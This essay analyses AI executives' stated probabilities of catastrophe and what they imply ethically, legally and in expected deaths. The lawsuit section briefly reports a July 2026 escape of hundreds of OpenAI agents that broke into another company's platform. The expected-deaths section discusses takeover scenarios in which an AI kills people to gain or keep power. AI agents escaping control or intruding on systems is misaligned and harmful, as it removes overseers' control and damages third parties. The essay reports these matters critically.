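# What stated extinction probabilities commit AI executives to doing

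## What have AI executives said about the chance of catastrophe?

Several heads of the handful of companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems have said publicly that the technology could end in disaster, and some have given odds. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spoken of 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which makes the Grok models, has gone as high as 20 percent. Both companies still develop new models. Critics see a contradiction and argue that anyone who believes such odds must back binding law, support a pause or leave the work. Executives and their defenders reply that the benefits are very large, that rivals would build the same thing anyway, and that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Judging that dispute requires knowing what the executives actually claimed, which the press has often reported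 imprecisely.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable yet built. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, whether or not any data support it, and "p(doom)" is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is ambiguous mainly because people disagree about what counts as comparable. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Extinction is the death of every human being. Catastrophe also includes mass death, civilizational collapse and a lasting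 loss of control.

### Amodei's figures

On 10 July 2023, Amodei spoke at the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah. He sorted AI's dangers into short, medium and long term, put existential risk at the extreme end of the long-term group, and advised people not to "freak out" about it yet. When the interviewer then asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist, he said his guess was that things would go really well, but "there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will ...". Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, called this reply ambivalent. Amodei did not say what going wrong would mean or by when it might happen.

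Amodei was more exact in another interview from 2023, where he put the chance that "something goes quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent". The quotation appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a web page accompanying a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Amodei said this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that the technology arrives and "everything goes fine". A disaster on the scale he described could be extinction, but on any ordinary reading it could also be a plague that killed a third of humanity.

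The best-known figure dates from 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios asked Amodei on stage in Washington for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, Amodei replied, "I really hate that term," and then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Because the two numbers add up to 100 percent and leave no chance of anything in between, he seems to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than giving a worked-out forecast.

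Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", but many readers have been told that this was his estimate of human extinction. VandeHei had asked him about doom, and Amodei objected to the term before giving a number. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity and reported his answer under that heading. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column set his earlier range of 10 to 25 percent beside Musk's figure and concluded that the makers of AI see a chance of 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, that it "wipes away our species". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* stayed closer to his words, interpreting them to include threats to whole societies, badly misused AI and runaway systems as well as existential risks. Since extinction is only one of the ways things could go really badly, his answer implies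 that he puts the chance of extinction at no more than 25 percent, but doesn't show how much lower his estimate is.

Amodei gave the same range in 2026 as in 2023, although AI had advanced enormously in between. In a Bloomberg interview released on 17 June, Emily Chang asked him whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. According to the published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he then reaffirmed a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational collapse and argued that Anthropic's actions lower the danger more than they raise it. By 13 September his tone had changed, and he was saying "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

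### The other company heads

It is harder to tell when Musk gave his estimate. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts it between 10 and 20 percent, and Axios reports it as a risk of up to 20 percent that AI could destroy the world. That description of the event is the reporters', and it gives no date by which the destruction would happen. In July 2025, after the release of the Grok 4 model, Musk said that "most likely it'll be good", and that if it was not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

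Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has a place in these lists without having supplied a number. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 he called himself optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but added that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". His optimism rested on a feedback that Axios also reported: the higher the risk climbs, the likelier humanity is to rally against it. So "pretty high" describes the danger before people respond to it, and his estimate of what remains afterwards must be lower. (It was Fridman, the host, who offered a figure, of about 10 percent.)

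Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, specified both an event and a time window. In an early interview he put the probability of human extinction "within a year of something like human-level AI" at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The year begins when such AI exists, so his answer gives no calendar date, and the tenfold range mostly shows that he did not know. His is still the only figure from a company founder or chief that unmistakably concerns extinction.

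Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked about the end of the world for longer than most of his rivals but has avoided putting odds on it. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* traces his statements over time. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". Taken literally, "probably, most likely" would mean a probability above 50%, but he said it as a quip and nobody seems to have held him to it.

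On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill pressed Sam Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (TMZ, 2026) reports that he called the odds "very low", refused to give even a range, and said that anyone with an exact number must be better at statistics or at predicting the future than he is. Six weeks later he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) describes a later post in which he named two ways for AI to go "very badly": humans lose control of it, or one person, company or country uses it to gain enormous power. He gave no probability for either.

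Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is not on the lists of p(doom) figures that Axios and Fortune printed in September 2026, but he has expressed alarm in other terms. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reported that he called for safeguards in the "precious window" before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals humans in every area.

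Other technology chief executives have mostly dismissed the subject, according to statements Obsolete collected up to late 2024. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, said he had never worried about the technology. The double-digit odds come from a few people, of whom only Amodei and Musk currently head companies.

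### Staff, a director and outsiders

The most explicit statement about extinction came from an employee, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning in September 2026, Hubinger backed him on X and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quoted his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that concern tends to rise with seniority. Hubinger gave the figure as his personal view, so it does not commit Anthropic or Amodei to anything.

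Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board as a non-executive director in September 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reported a lecture he gave that November. Christiano said there was "maybe" a "20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Separately, he said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would bring "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". The second estimate is conditional on a policy, and hardly anyone else in this record says what course of development their odds assume.

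Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, gives an estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Sources again differ on what the number refers to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* applies it to human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies it to "AI-driven catastrophe". Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Estimates from other outsiders cover nearly the whole range. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

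| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Time window | Safeguards assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | 10 or 20% | AI "will go wrong" | None | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None | Not stated |
| Amodei, Sept. 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Not stated |
| Amodei, June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilizational collapse, as summarized | None reported | None reported |
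| Musk, various dates | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world, as reported | None | Not stated |
| Legg, early interview | 5–50% | Human extinction | A year from roughly human-level AI | Not stated |
| Hubinger, Sept. 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | Not stated |
| Christiano, Nov. 2026 | About 20% | Death, enslavement or severe disruption | One year | Not stated |
| Christiano, Nov. 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | None | Fastest, easiest development |
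| Hinton, various dates | 10–20% | Extinction or catastrophe, depending on the report | None | Not stated |

Ranking these people by their percentages would be a mistake. Hubinger's "above 10 percent" sounds milder than Amodei's 25 percent, but it is in one way the stronger claim because it covers only extinction and sets a deadline. Since extinction is one kind of catastrophe, a person who held both credences would have to believe that more than two in five catastrophic futures would involve human extinction. Nothing Amodei has said on the record commits him to that belief.

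### What a panel of experts said

The estimates of a few executives can be compared with those of many specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The study surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and covered 24 AI risks. For each risk within their expertise, panelists divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and once assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

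Under the first assumption, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It gave the highest estimate, 21.5 percent, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. With mitigation, both estimates fell to 12 percent, and the estimate for misaligned AI fell from 17 percent to 9 percent.

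These figures are similar to the executives' numbers, but they describe a far smaller event. The study counted as catastrophic anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on a civilizational scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and the Covid-19 pandemic passed the thresholds for both deaths and losses. Adding the 24 figures together would not give a total chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would occur. The study supports the view that informed people see a serious chance of great harm within five years, but it does not confirm a 10 or 25 percent chance of extinction.

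The nearest comparison for extinction gives less support to the high estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3 percent over the whole century. They also note that tournaments defining catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030. Those forecasters had not seen the models of 2026, so their low estimates may be out of date. Still, the definition of catastrophe explains much of the gap between 0.35 percent and 21.5 percent.

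### The question of September 2026

Few of these distinctions reached the public. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, which Lichtenberg compares with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation message from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside heard a manufacturer's safety warning, of the kind that would ground an aircraft. Senators took up the warning within days, and by then lawmakers, investors and many ordinary readers were asking why the people who build this technology are doing so if they believe it could destroy us. Coxon's own explanation, relayed by TechSpot, was that Anthropic's staff trust nobody else to act responsibly.

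## What does stating such a probability commit a speaker to?

When people asked in September 2026 why anyone would build a thing they believe could destroy us, many meant it as an accusation. They were making the charge of inconsistency: the claim that nobody can defend both an executive's stated odds and the conduct of that executive's company. Critics usually fit the charge into one sentence, which hides how much it assumes. Spelled out, it runs like this:

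1. The speaker believes that AI has a substantial chance, say 10 to 25 percent, of ending in catastrophe.
2. The company's work adds to that chance.
3. Nothing outweighs the added risk, and nothing else licenses the company to impose it.
4. A better course is open to the speaker, such as backing binding law, pausing or resigning.
5. So the speaker must take that course.

The familiar defences each deny a premise. People who call the number a guess or an advertisement deny premise 1. The comparative safety defence, that a careful developer lowers total risk by taking part, denies premise 2. The replaceability defence, that stopping changes little because others would do the same work, counts against premise 2 and also premise 4, since a resignation that changes nothing is hardly a better course. People who point to the cures and wealth that AI may bring deny premise 3, as would an executive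 who could show that the people at risk had agreed to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects two premises when he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If it is infeasible, premise 4 fails for that course, and if it is undesirable, something outweighs the risk and premise 3 fails.

What the argument proves depends on whether premises 2 to 4 describe the speaker's beliefs or the facts. Critics who accuse Amodei of inconsistency must show that he accepts all of these premises, and he plainly doesn't. If they accuse him of wrongdoing instead, the premises have to be true, whatever he thinks of them. Most critics accuse him of inconsistency but argue that he is doing something wrong.

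### A probability is not yet a reason to stop

A stated probability commits a speaker to an action only when combined with views about how good or bad the outcomes are, what else one could do, and what one may do to other people. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 20 percent risk of death has not committed herself to cancelling it. The patient may be certain to die without it, may value the extra years highly, and may have agreed. But it would be wrong for a surgeon to operate at the same risk on a healthy stranger without asking.

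Without such views, even certainty would not commit a speaker to any action. John Broome's *Is rationality normative?* (2007) discusses David Hume's remark that reason does not forbid a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Broome thinks this preference is obviously very immoral, but on Hume's view it isn't irrational, because it doesn't conflict with anything else the man believes or wants. An executive who expected catastrophe and didn't mind would be consistent in the same way, though the attitude would be appalling.

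### Three ways to become consistent again

Philosophers distinguish having good reasons for one's attitudes from having attitudes that fit together, which they call structural rationality. One standard requirement of structural rationality is that a person who believes she ought to do something intends to do it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip set out two readings of this requirement in *Structural Rationality*. On the narrow-scope reading, if you believe you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires only that you not have the belief without the intention.

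In their example, Ava, an environmental activist, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to do so. On the wide reading, she can also satisfy the requirement by dropping her belief, which is surely the better result. The classic statement of the wide reading is Broome's *Normative requirements* (1999). Part of the reading's appeal is that it implies people can't create obligations for themselves merely by believing or wanting something. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* gives the example of someone who wants to kill a rich aunt. Cyanide may be the means, but the paper takes it as plain that this person ought not to give it to her.

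Suppose an executive believes that the odds of catastrophe are 25 percent and that nobody may expose others to such odds, yet he continues to expose them. On the wide-scope reading, he can resolve this inconsistency by changing his conduct, his estimate or his principle. The popular version of the charge ("you said 25 percent, so you must stop") is narrow-scope and leaves out the last two options. He might reply that on reflection the chance is nearer 2 percent, or that he now thinks a 25 percent risk is acceptable when the alternative is worse.

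However, he may not choose freely among these ways out. According to Kiesewetter and Worsnip, many defenders of the wide reading add separate "basing prohibitions", which govern what one attitude may rest on. A person may not drop the belief that she ought to do something merely because she doesn't intend to do it. The same surely holds for a probability. An executive may lower his estimate because researchers have found a reliable way to inspect what a model is doing, but not because a lower figure would suit the company's plans. Relaxing a principle just when it becomes difficult to follow is suspect for the same reason.

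*Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplement to an encyclopedia entry on instrumental rationality, raises a related difficulty. If a person cannot change some of the conflicting attitudes, only one way to resolve the conflict is left. Similarly, if the evidence does not let the executive lower the probability, and the executive cannot honestly give up the principle, only the conduct can change. A critic who argues from consistency that an executive should act differently must therefore show that the probability should stay where it is and that the executive really holds the principle, and quoting the probability is not enough to show either.

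How long a speaker has held an estimate also matters. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss "rational delay", the idea that limited beings deserve no criticism for needing a while to bring their attitudes into line. That would excuse someone who had raised his estimate last month, but it does little to excuse Amodei, who gave the same range in 2023 and in 2026.

Broome is not sure that incoherence is a reason to change. He examines several arguments that we ought to be rational because rationality requires it, finds none of them satisfactory, and remains agnostic. If he is right to hesitate, a critic who proves an executive incoherent has found a fault in the executive's thinking but must still show that it matters.

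### Hypocrisy and wrongdoing

Many critics would say that the real complaint is hypocrisy. Isserow and Klein (2017) point out in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that a gap between words and deeds is not enough to make someone a hypocrite, since people also change their minds and give in to temptation. On their account, hypocrites are people whose actions do not match their judgments, and who thereby undermine their own claim to moral authority, the standing that makes a community take someone's moral pronouncements seriously. *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* proposes a different, three-part test. A hypocrite tends to communicate commitment to a norm or ideal, has a history of failing to live up to it, and is unjustifiably unwilling to accept blame from others for those failures.

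Both accounts require a moral stance, but a statement such as "There is a 25 percent chance this goes badly" is only a forecast. By these standards, Altman is more open to criticism than Amodei. Although he has never given a number, he did state a norm when he said in September 2026 that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. He would presumably reply that the odds are very low, but accepting even very low odds is a gamble, so he must either soften the norm or deny that OpenAI is taking any such risk.

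Amodei is vulnerable too. He writes that Anthropic is meant to show "by example" that responsible practices are possible, and a company that hopes to lead by example depends on the kind of authority that Isserow and Klein describe. But he concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes", which is some evidence against the unwillingness to accept blame that the commitment account requires.

*The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* distinguishes several types of hypocrite, which suggest different complaints about a laboratory. A clear-eyed hypocrite only pretends to care about the norm. An exception-seeking hypocrite believes in the norm but wrongly persuades himself that it doesn't apply to his case. Someone who thinks that reckless AI development is wrong, but that his company's development isn't reckless, is either an exception-seeking hypocrite or correct. Which he is depends on premises 2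 and 3, so calling him a hypocrite can't settle the argument about his conduct.

Whether someone is doing wrong is a separate question from whether they are consistent. Ava would be consistent if she set about killing everybody, and an executive might be muddled or hypocritical and still be doing what is best for the world. Accusing executives of hypocrisy may even do harm. In *Hypocrisy in Politics*, O'Brien and Whelan (2023) argue, partly on feminist grounds, that calling out hypocrisy in politics is worse than the hypocrisy itself. Their subject is politicians, but there is a clear parallel in AI. If the public punishes only the executives who give odds, the others will learn to keep quiet.

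### "It is only a guess"

The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) wrote *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* in response to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. He argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists for extinction caused by AI. Nobody has observed such an extinction, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about Covid-19, by contrast, had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold also notes that Hubinger left college in 2019. He accepts that subjective probabilities can help a person compare and revise beliefs, but objects to announcing them to a public that will take "10%" from the head of alignment science as a measurement.

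Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits would not predict the future when Hall (2026) interviewed him for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. He said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

Gold is right about publication, but his point does not remove the speaker's commitment. A person's credence still guides their choices, and someone who has to decide without data has nothing else to go on. Going ahead as though the chance were zero would also rest on an estimate, and a less defensible one. Gold himself says that AI "of course" poses serious risks. The argument would be just as strong if Hubinger had said only that he thought there was a serious chance of everybody dying, because premise 1 requires a chance too large to ignore, not a particular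 figure.

The objection does rule out treating these probabilities as precise. Critics cannot base fine calculations on an executive's figure of 25 percent and also say that he has no idea what he is talking about. An executive, in turn, cannot cite the vagueness only as a reason to think the risk is lower than he stated, since a guess of 10 percent is as likely to be too low as too high.

### "It is only marketing"

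On this view, the warnings advertise the product by implying that anything that might end the world must be very powerful. Even if that is so, premise 1 stands if the executive means what he says. If he doesn't, he avoids the charge of inconsistency but faces one that is no better, that he misled the public, the legislators who act on his testimony and the employees who joined because they believed him.

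The dilemma is slightly too simple, because sincerity comes in degrees. Someone who says 25 percent but privately believes 5 percent has misled his audience, and his private estimate still bears on what he should do. Sincerity also establishes only premise 1, that an executive is bound to take his estimate seriously in deciding what to do. The rest of the argument depends on the other premises.

The evidence is mostly against the marketing theory. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", since the concerns are decades old and predate both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies therefore did not invent the worry, but some executives who repeat it may still be insincere, and Krueger allowed that some may exaggerate to promote a product. Hubinger's post is harder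 to explain as promotion. It says that Hubinger's employer has no plan for the central safety problem, and Hall's remark that no public relations team would have approved it seems fair.

Krueger's explanation was that the executives are frightened, would like someone to defuse the race, and generally don't believe anyone can. He thinks they are wrong about this, because governments could cut off the supply of computer chips. If he has read them correctly, much of the disagreement is over premise 4.

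### Amodei's reply about dice

In November 2026, Amodei published an argument that the risk of disaster from AI depends on developers' choices. He writes that people used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, or imagined that building it was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks this picture is wrong because safeguards and testing affect whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon. The risk of losing control of a model likewise depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the risk can never be zero, but writes of the dangers that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

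This is correct as a remark about risk in general, and it rules out the view that a p(doom) is a property of the technology, like a melting point. Whether it helps with Amodei's own number depends on whether that number is a conditional estimate or an all-in one. A conditional estimate is the probability of disaster if people follow a certain course. Christiano's "coin flip" is conditional because it assumes that companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and the natural response to it is to choose another course. An all-in estimate is the probability of disaster given everything the speaker expects people to do, including himself.

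Amodei's figure looks like an all-in estimate, since he stated no conditions. Hubinger gave his figure alongside the statement that Anthropic was trying its best, so he too seems to have already counted the company's efforts. Anyone who answers such an estimate by saying that good choices reduce the risk is counting the same efforts twice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of disaster is 2 percent ("very small") if people choose well and 50 percent if they choose badly. An overall estimate of 25 percent then implies about a 48 percent chance that people choose badly, since 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 50 is roughly 25. Even if bad choices made disaster certain, the chance of bad choices would have to be a little over 23 percent. So a person who believes both that good choices make the risk very small and that the overall risk is 25 percent must have rather low confidence in the people choosing.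 Most of them work for other companies and for governments, and Amodei can influence them but cannot decide for them.

The dice reply does succeed against a hasty step from premise 1 to premise 2. An overall estimate of 25 percent does not show how much one company changes the risk. Without Anthropic, the risk might be 30 percent, in which case the company is doing a great deal of good, or 20 percent, in which case it is doing terrible harm. Amodei believes the former. He may be right, but the estimate alone cannot establish it, so he needs to argue for it, just as his critics need to argue for the reverse.

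In the same essay he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this commits Anthropic to very little, because the company would have to stop only if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. A 25 percent chance of disaster leaves a 75 percent chance of success, so a person can think safety possible while putting the risk of catastrophe at a level no other industry would tolerate. A promise to stop above some stated level of risk, or in the absence of a working plan, would be much harder to keep.

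### Newport's objection

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* in September 2026 in response to Hubinger's admission that there was no such plan for superintelligence. Newport describes employees of an American company announcing that they are building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction, that they probably can't avoid deploying it by accident, and that they have no interest in stopping. "Threatened" is the wrong word, because a threat expresses an intention and Hubinger was expressing a fear. But Newport's complaint still holds, because people who knowingly continue with something they think is this dangerous need a justification whether or not they want the result.

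Newport himself does not share the fear. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, so he rejects the estimate on which the charge of inconsistency rests. He worries about a narrow class of systems: programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out, run for days without supervision, have hacking tools, and lack the usual safeguards. He wants the companies to stop developing these systems. He thinks stopping would cost them essentially no projected revenue, because most of what customers want from AI doesn't require them.

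This addition makes premise 4 much easier to defend, because the better course might be to drop one dangerous line of work rather than halt everything. But Newport gives no figures for the revenue, and a company that expects long-running agents to do most of its future business would dispute the claim. His remedy also fits his own diagnosis better than Hubinger's. If the danger lies in superintelligence, taking the hacking tools away from today's agents would not remove it.

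### The lawsuit of November 2026

Newport ended by suggesting that Congress take its turn. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a court order barring the companies from further developing products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

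The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and also allege a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to make better AI
- work towards AGI or superintelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they carry a risk of catastrophe
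- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that could slip out of their makers' control

Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they have been injured themselves, because they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threatened harms.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the leaders' warnings early on: Altman's 2015 quip about the end of the world, Amodei's 25 percent, and Musk's talk of "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs write of the companies' warnings in general, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Amodei accurately. They also accuse the defendants in general of giving intolerably high odds of extreme devastation, up to the death of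 every human being, but Amodei's figure is not specifically about extinction.

The legal commitment differs from the philosophical one because the plaintiffs use the warnings as evidence that the companies know of the danger, rather than asking the court to hold Amodei to his forecast as though it were a promise. The court would still have to find that some practice is unlawful or a nuisance. An undated 25 percent chance of something going "really, really badly" is weak evidence. The incidents in the opening paragraph are stronger, including the July 2026 escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into another company's platform. So is a statement the plaintiffs cite from Anthropic's amended share registration of 10 November, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite. Companies can face liability for false statements to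 investors, so this statement is harder to dismiss as marketing than a remark on a stage.

A company can also be sued without having stated a probability. Meta is a defendant, and the strongest statement the plaintiffs quote from Zuckerberg is that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" about safety and human control.

By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment to reporters. Other plaintiffs are asking for narrower orders. Claims Journal reports that Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Slowing down also carries a legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated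 Press, 2026) reports that a suit filed in September accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

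## How many expected deaths do the numbers imply, and how many fall to one company?

The November lawsuit names five companies over the same danger. Multiplying an executive's stated probability of extinction by the number of people alive gives the expected deaths from the whole industry. One company's share has to be calculated differently and can be negative, which would mean the company lowers the total.

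### The total

Expected deaths are the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as about 8.3 billion people. A 10 percent chance of extinction therefore means about 830 million expected deaths, and a 25 percent chance means about 2.1 billion. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 8.2 billion, which would lower the 10 percent result by only 10 million, far less than the uncertainty in the odds.

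Amodei's 25 percent covers other catastrophes as well as extinction, so the larger total does not follow from it. If extinction made up a third of that probability, a share chosen only for illustration, the chance of extinction would be about 8.3 percent and expected deaths would be about 690 million. That is a minimum, because it counts no deaths from the other catastrophes. If those killed a tenth of humanity on average, they would add about 140 million expected deaths and bring the total back to 830 million.

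Estimates differ on how many people would die if AI systems seized control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess of a 25 percent chance of extinction, with about half of all living people dying on average. An AI that cared nothing for people would probably kill them as a by-product of expanding its industry. But sparing them would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, so even a slight preference for keeping them alive might be enough to save them. However, killing people could also help an AI gain or keep power. One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with about 85 percent in the post. The reader's lower estimate implies far more deaths.

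| Chance of the bad outcome | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | 830 million |
| 25% | Everyone | 2.1 billion |
| 25% | Everyone in a third of cases, nobody otherwise | 690 million |
| 25% | Everyone in a third of cases, a tenth of humanity otherwise | 830 million |
| 25% | Half of humanity on average, as Redwood Research guesses for a takeover | 1.0 billion |

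A speaker who says 25 percent may be implying anywhere from several hundred million to two billion expected deaths, depending on what the 25 percent refers to.

### One company's difference

None of these totals is the toll of a single company. What one company adds is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = total risk with the company − total risk without it

If a company's participation raises the chance of extinction from 20 to 20.1 percent, it adds 8.3 million expected deaths (0.001 × 8.3 billion people), roughly the population of New York City. If it instead lowers the chance from 20 to 19 percent, it saves 83 million lives in expectation.

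Whether a company raises or lowers the risk matters more than the probability its executive states. Suppose one executive puts the risk at 25 percent and her company has lowered it from 26, while another puts it at 2 percent and his company has raised it from 1.9. Her company reduces expected deaths by 83 million and his increases them by 8.3 million, even though her estimate sounds far more alarming.

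In these terms, Amodei believes that Anthropic's marginal risk is negative, though he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Supporting that belief requires estimating how much Anthropic might raise or lower the risk, as well as which is more likely. Suppose someone is 75 percent confident that a company lowers the risk by one percentage point, but thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it raises the risk by four. The expected change is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point, or about 21 million expected deaths. That person would have to conclude that, on balance, the company should not be doing this work, despite being fairly sure that it helps.

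The risk without the company is the harder term to estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's future. He nevertheless took a job at Anthropic, partly because he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. He is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he cautions that imagining its absence also means imagining what its staff would do instead, perhaps at rivals, at nonprofits or in government. Anthropic has drawn in so many people who worry about safety that leaving out their work elsewhere would make the company look better than it should.

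"Without the company" can also refer to different alternatives. Amodei compares the world with one in which nobody founded Anthropic, which is the right comparison for judging the company's record. Someone deciding what Anthropic should do in December 2026 has to compare the options still open, such as closing, or giving up frontier models and publishing safety research. Even a good overall record would not justify every decision. If a company lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point but would lower it by one and a half if it cancelled a particular model, going ahead with that model adds about 42 million expected deaths.

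Carlsmith also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important role in it. That is compatible with a negative marginal risk. For example, a company's models might have a 3% chance of causing the catastrophe, while its presence lowers the risk from its rivals by four percentage points. The total risk would fall by one point, but the company could still be the one that causes the catastrophe.

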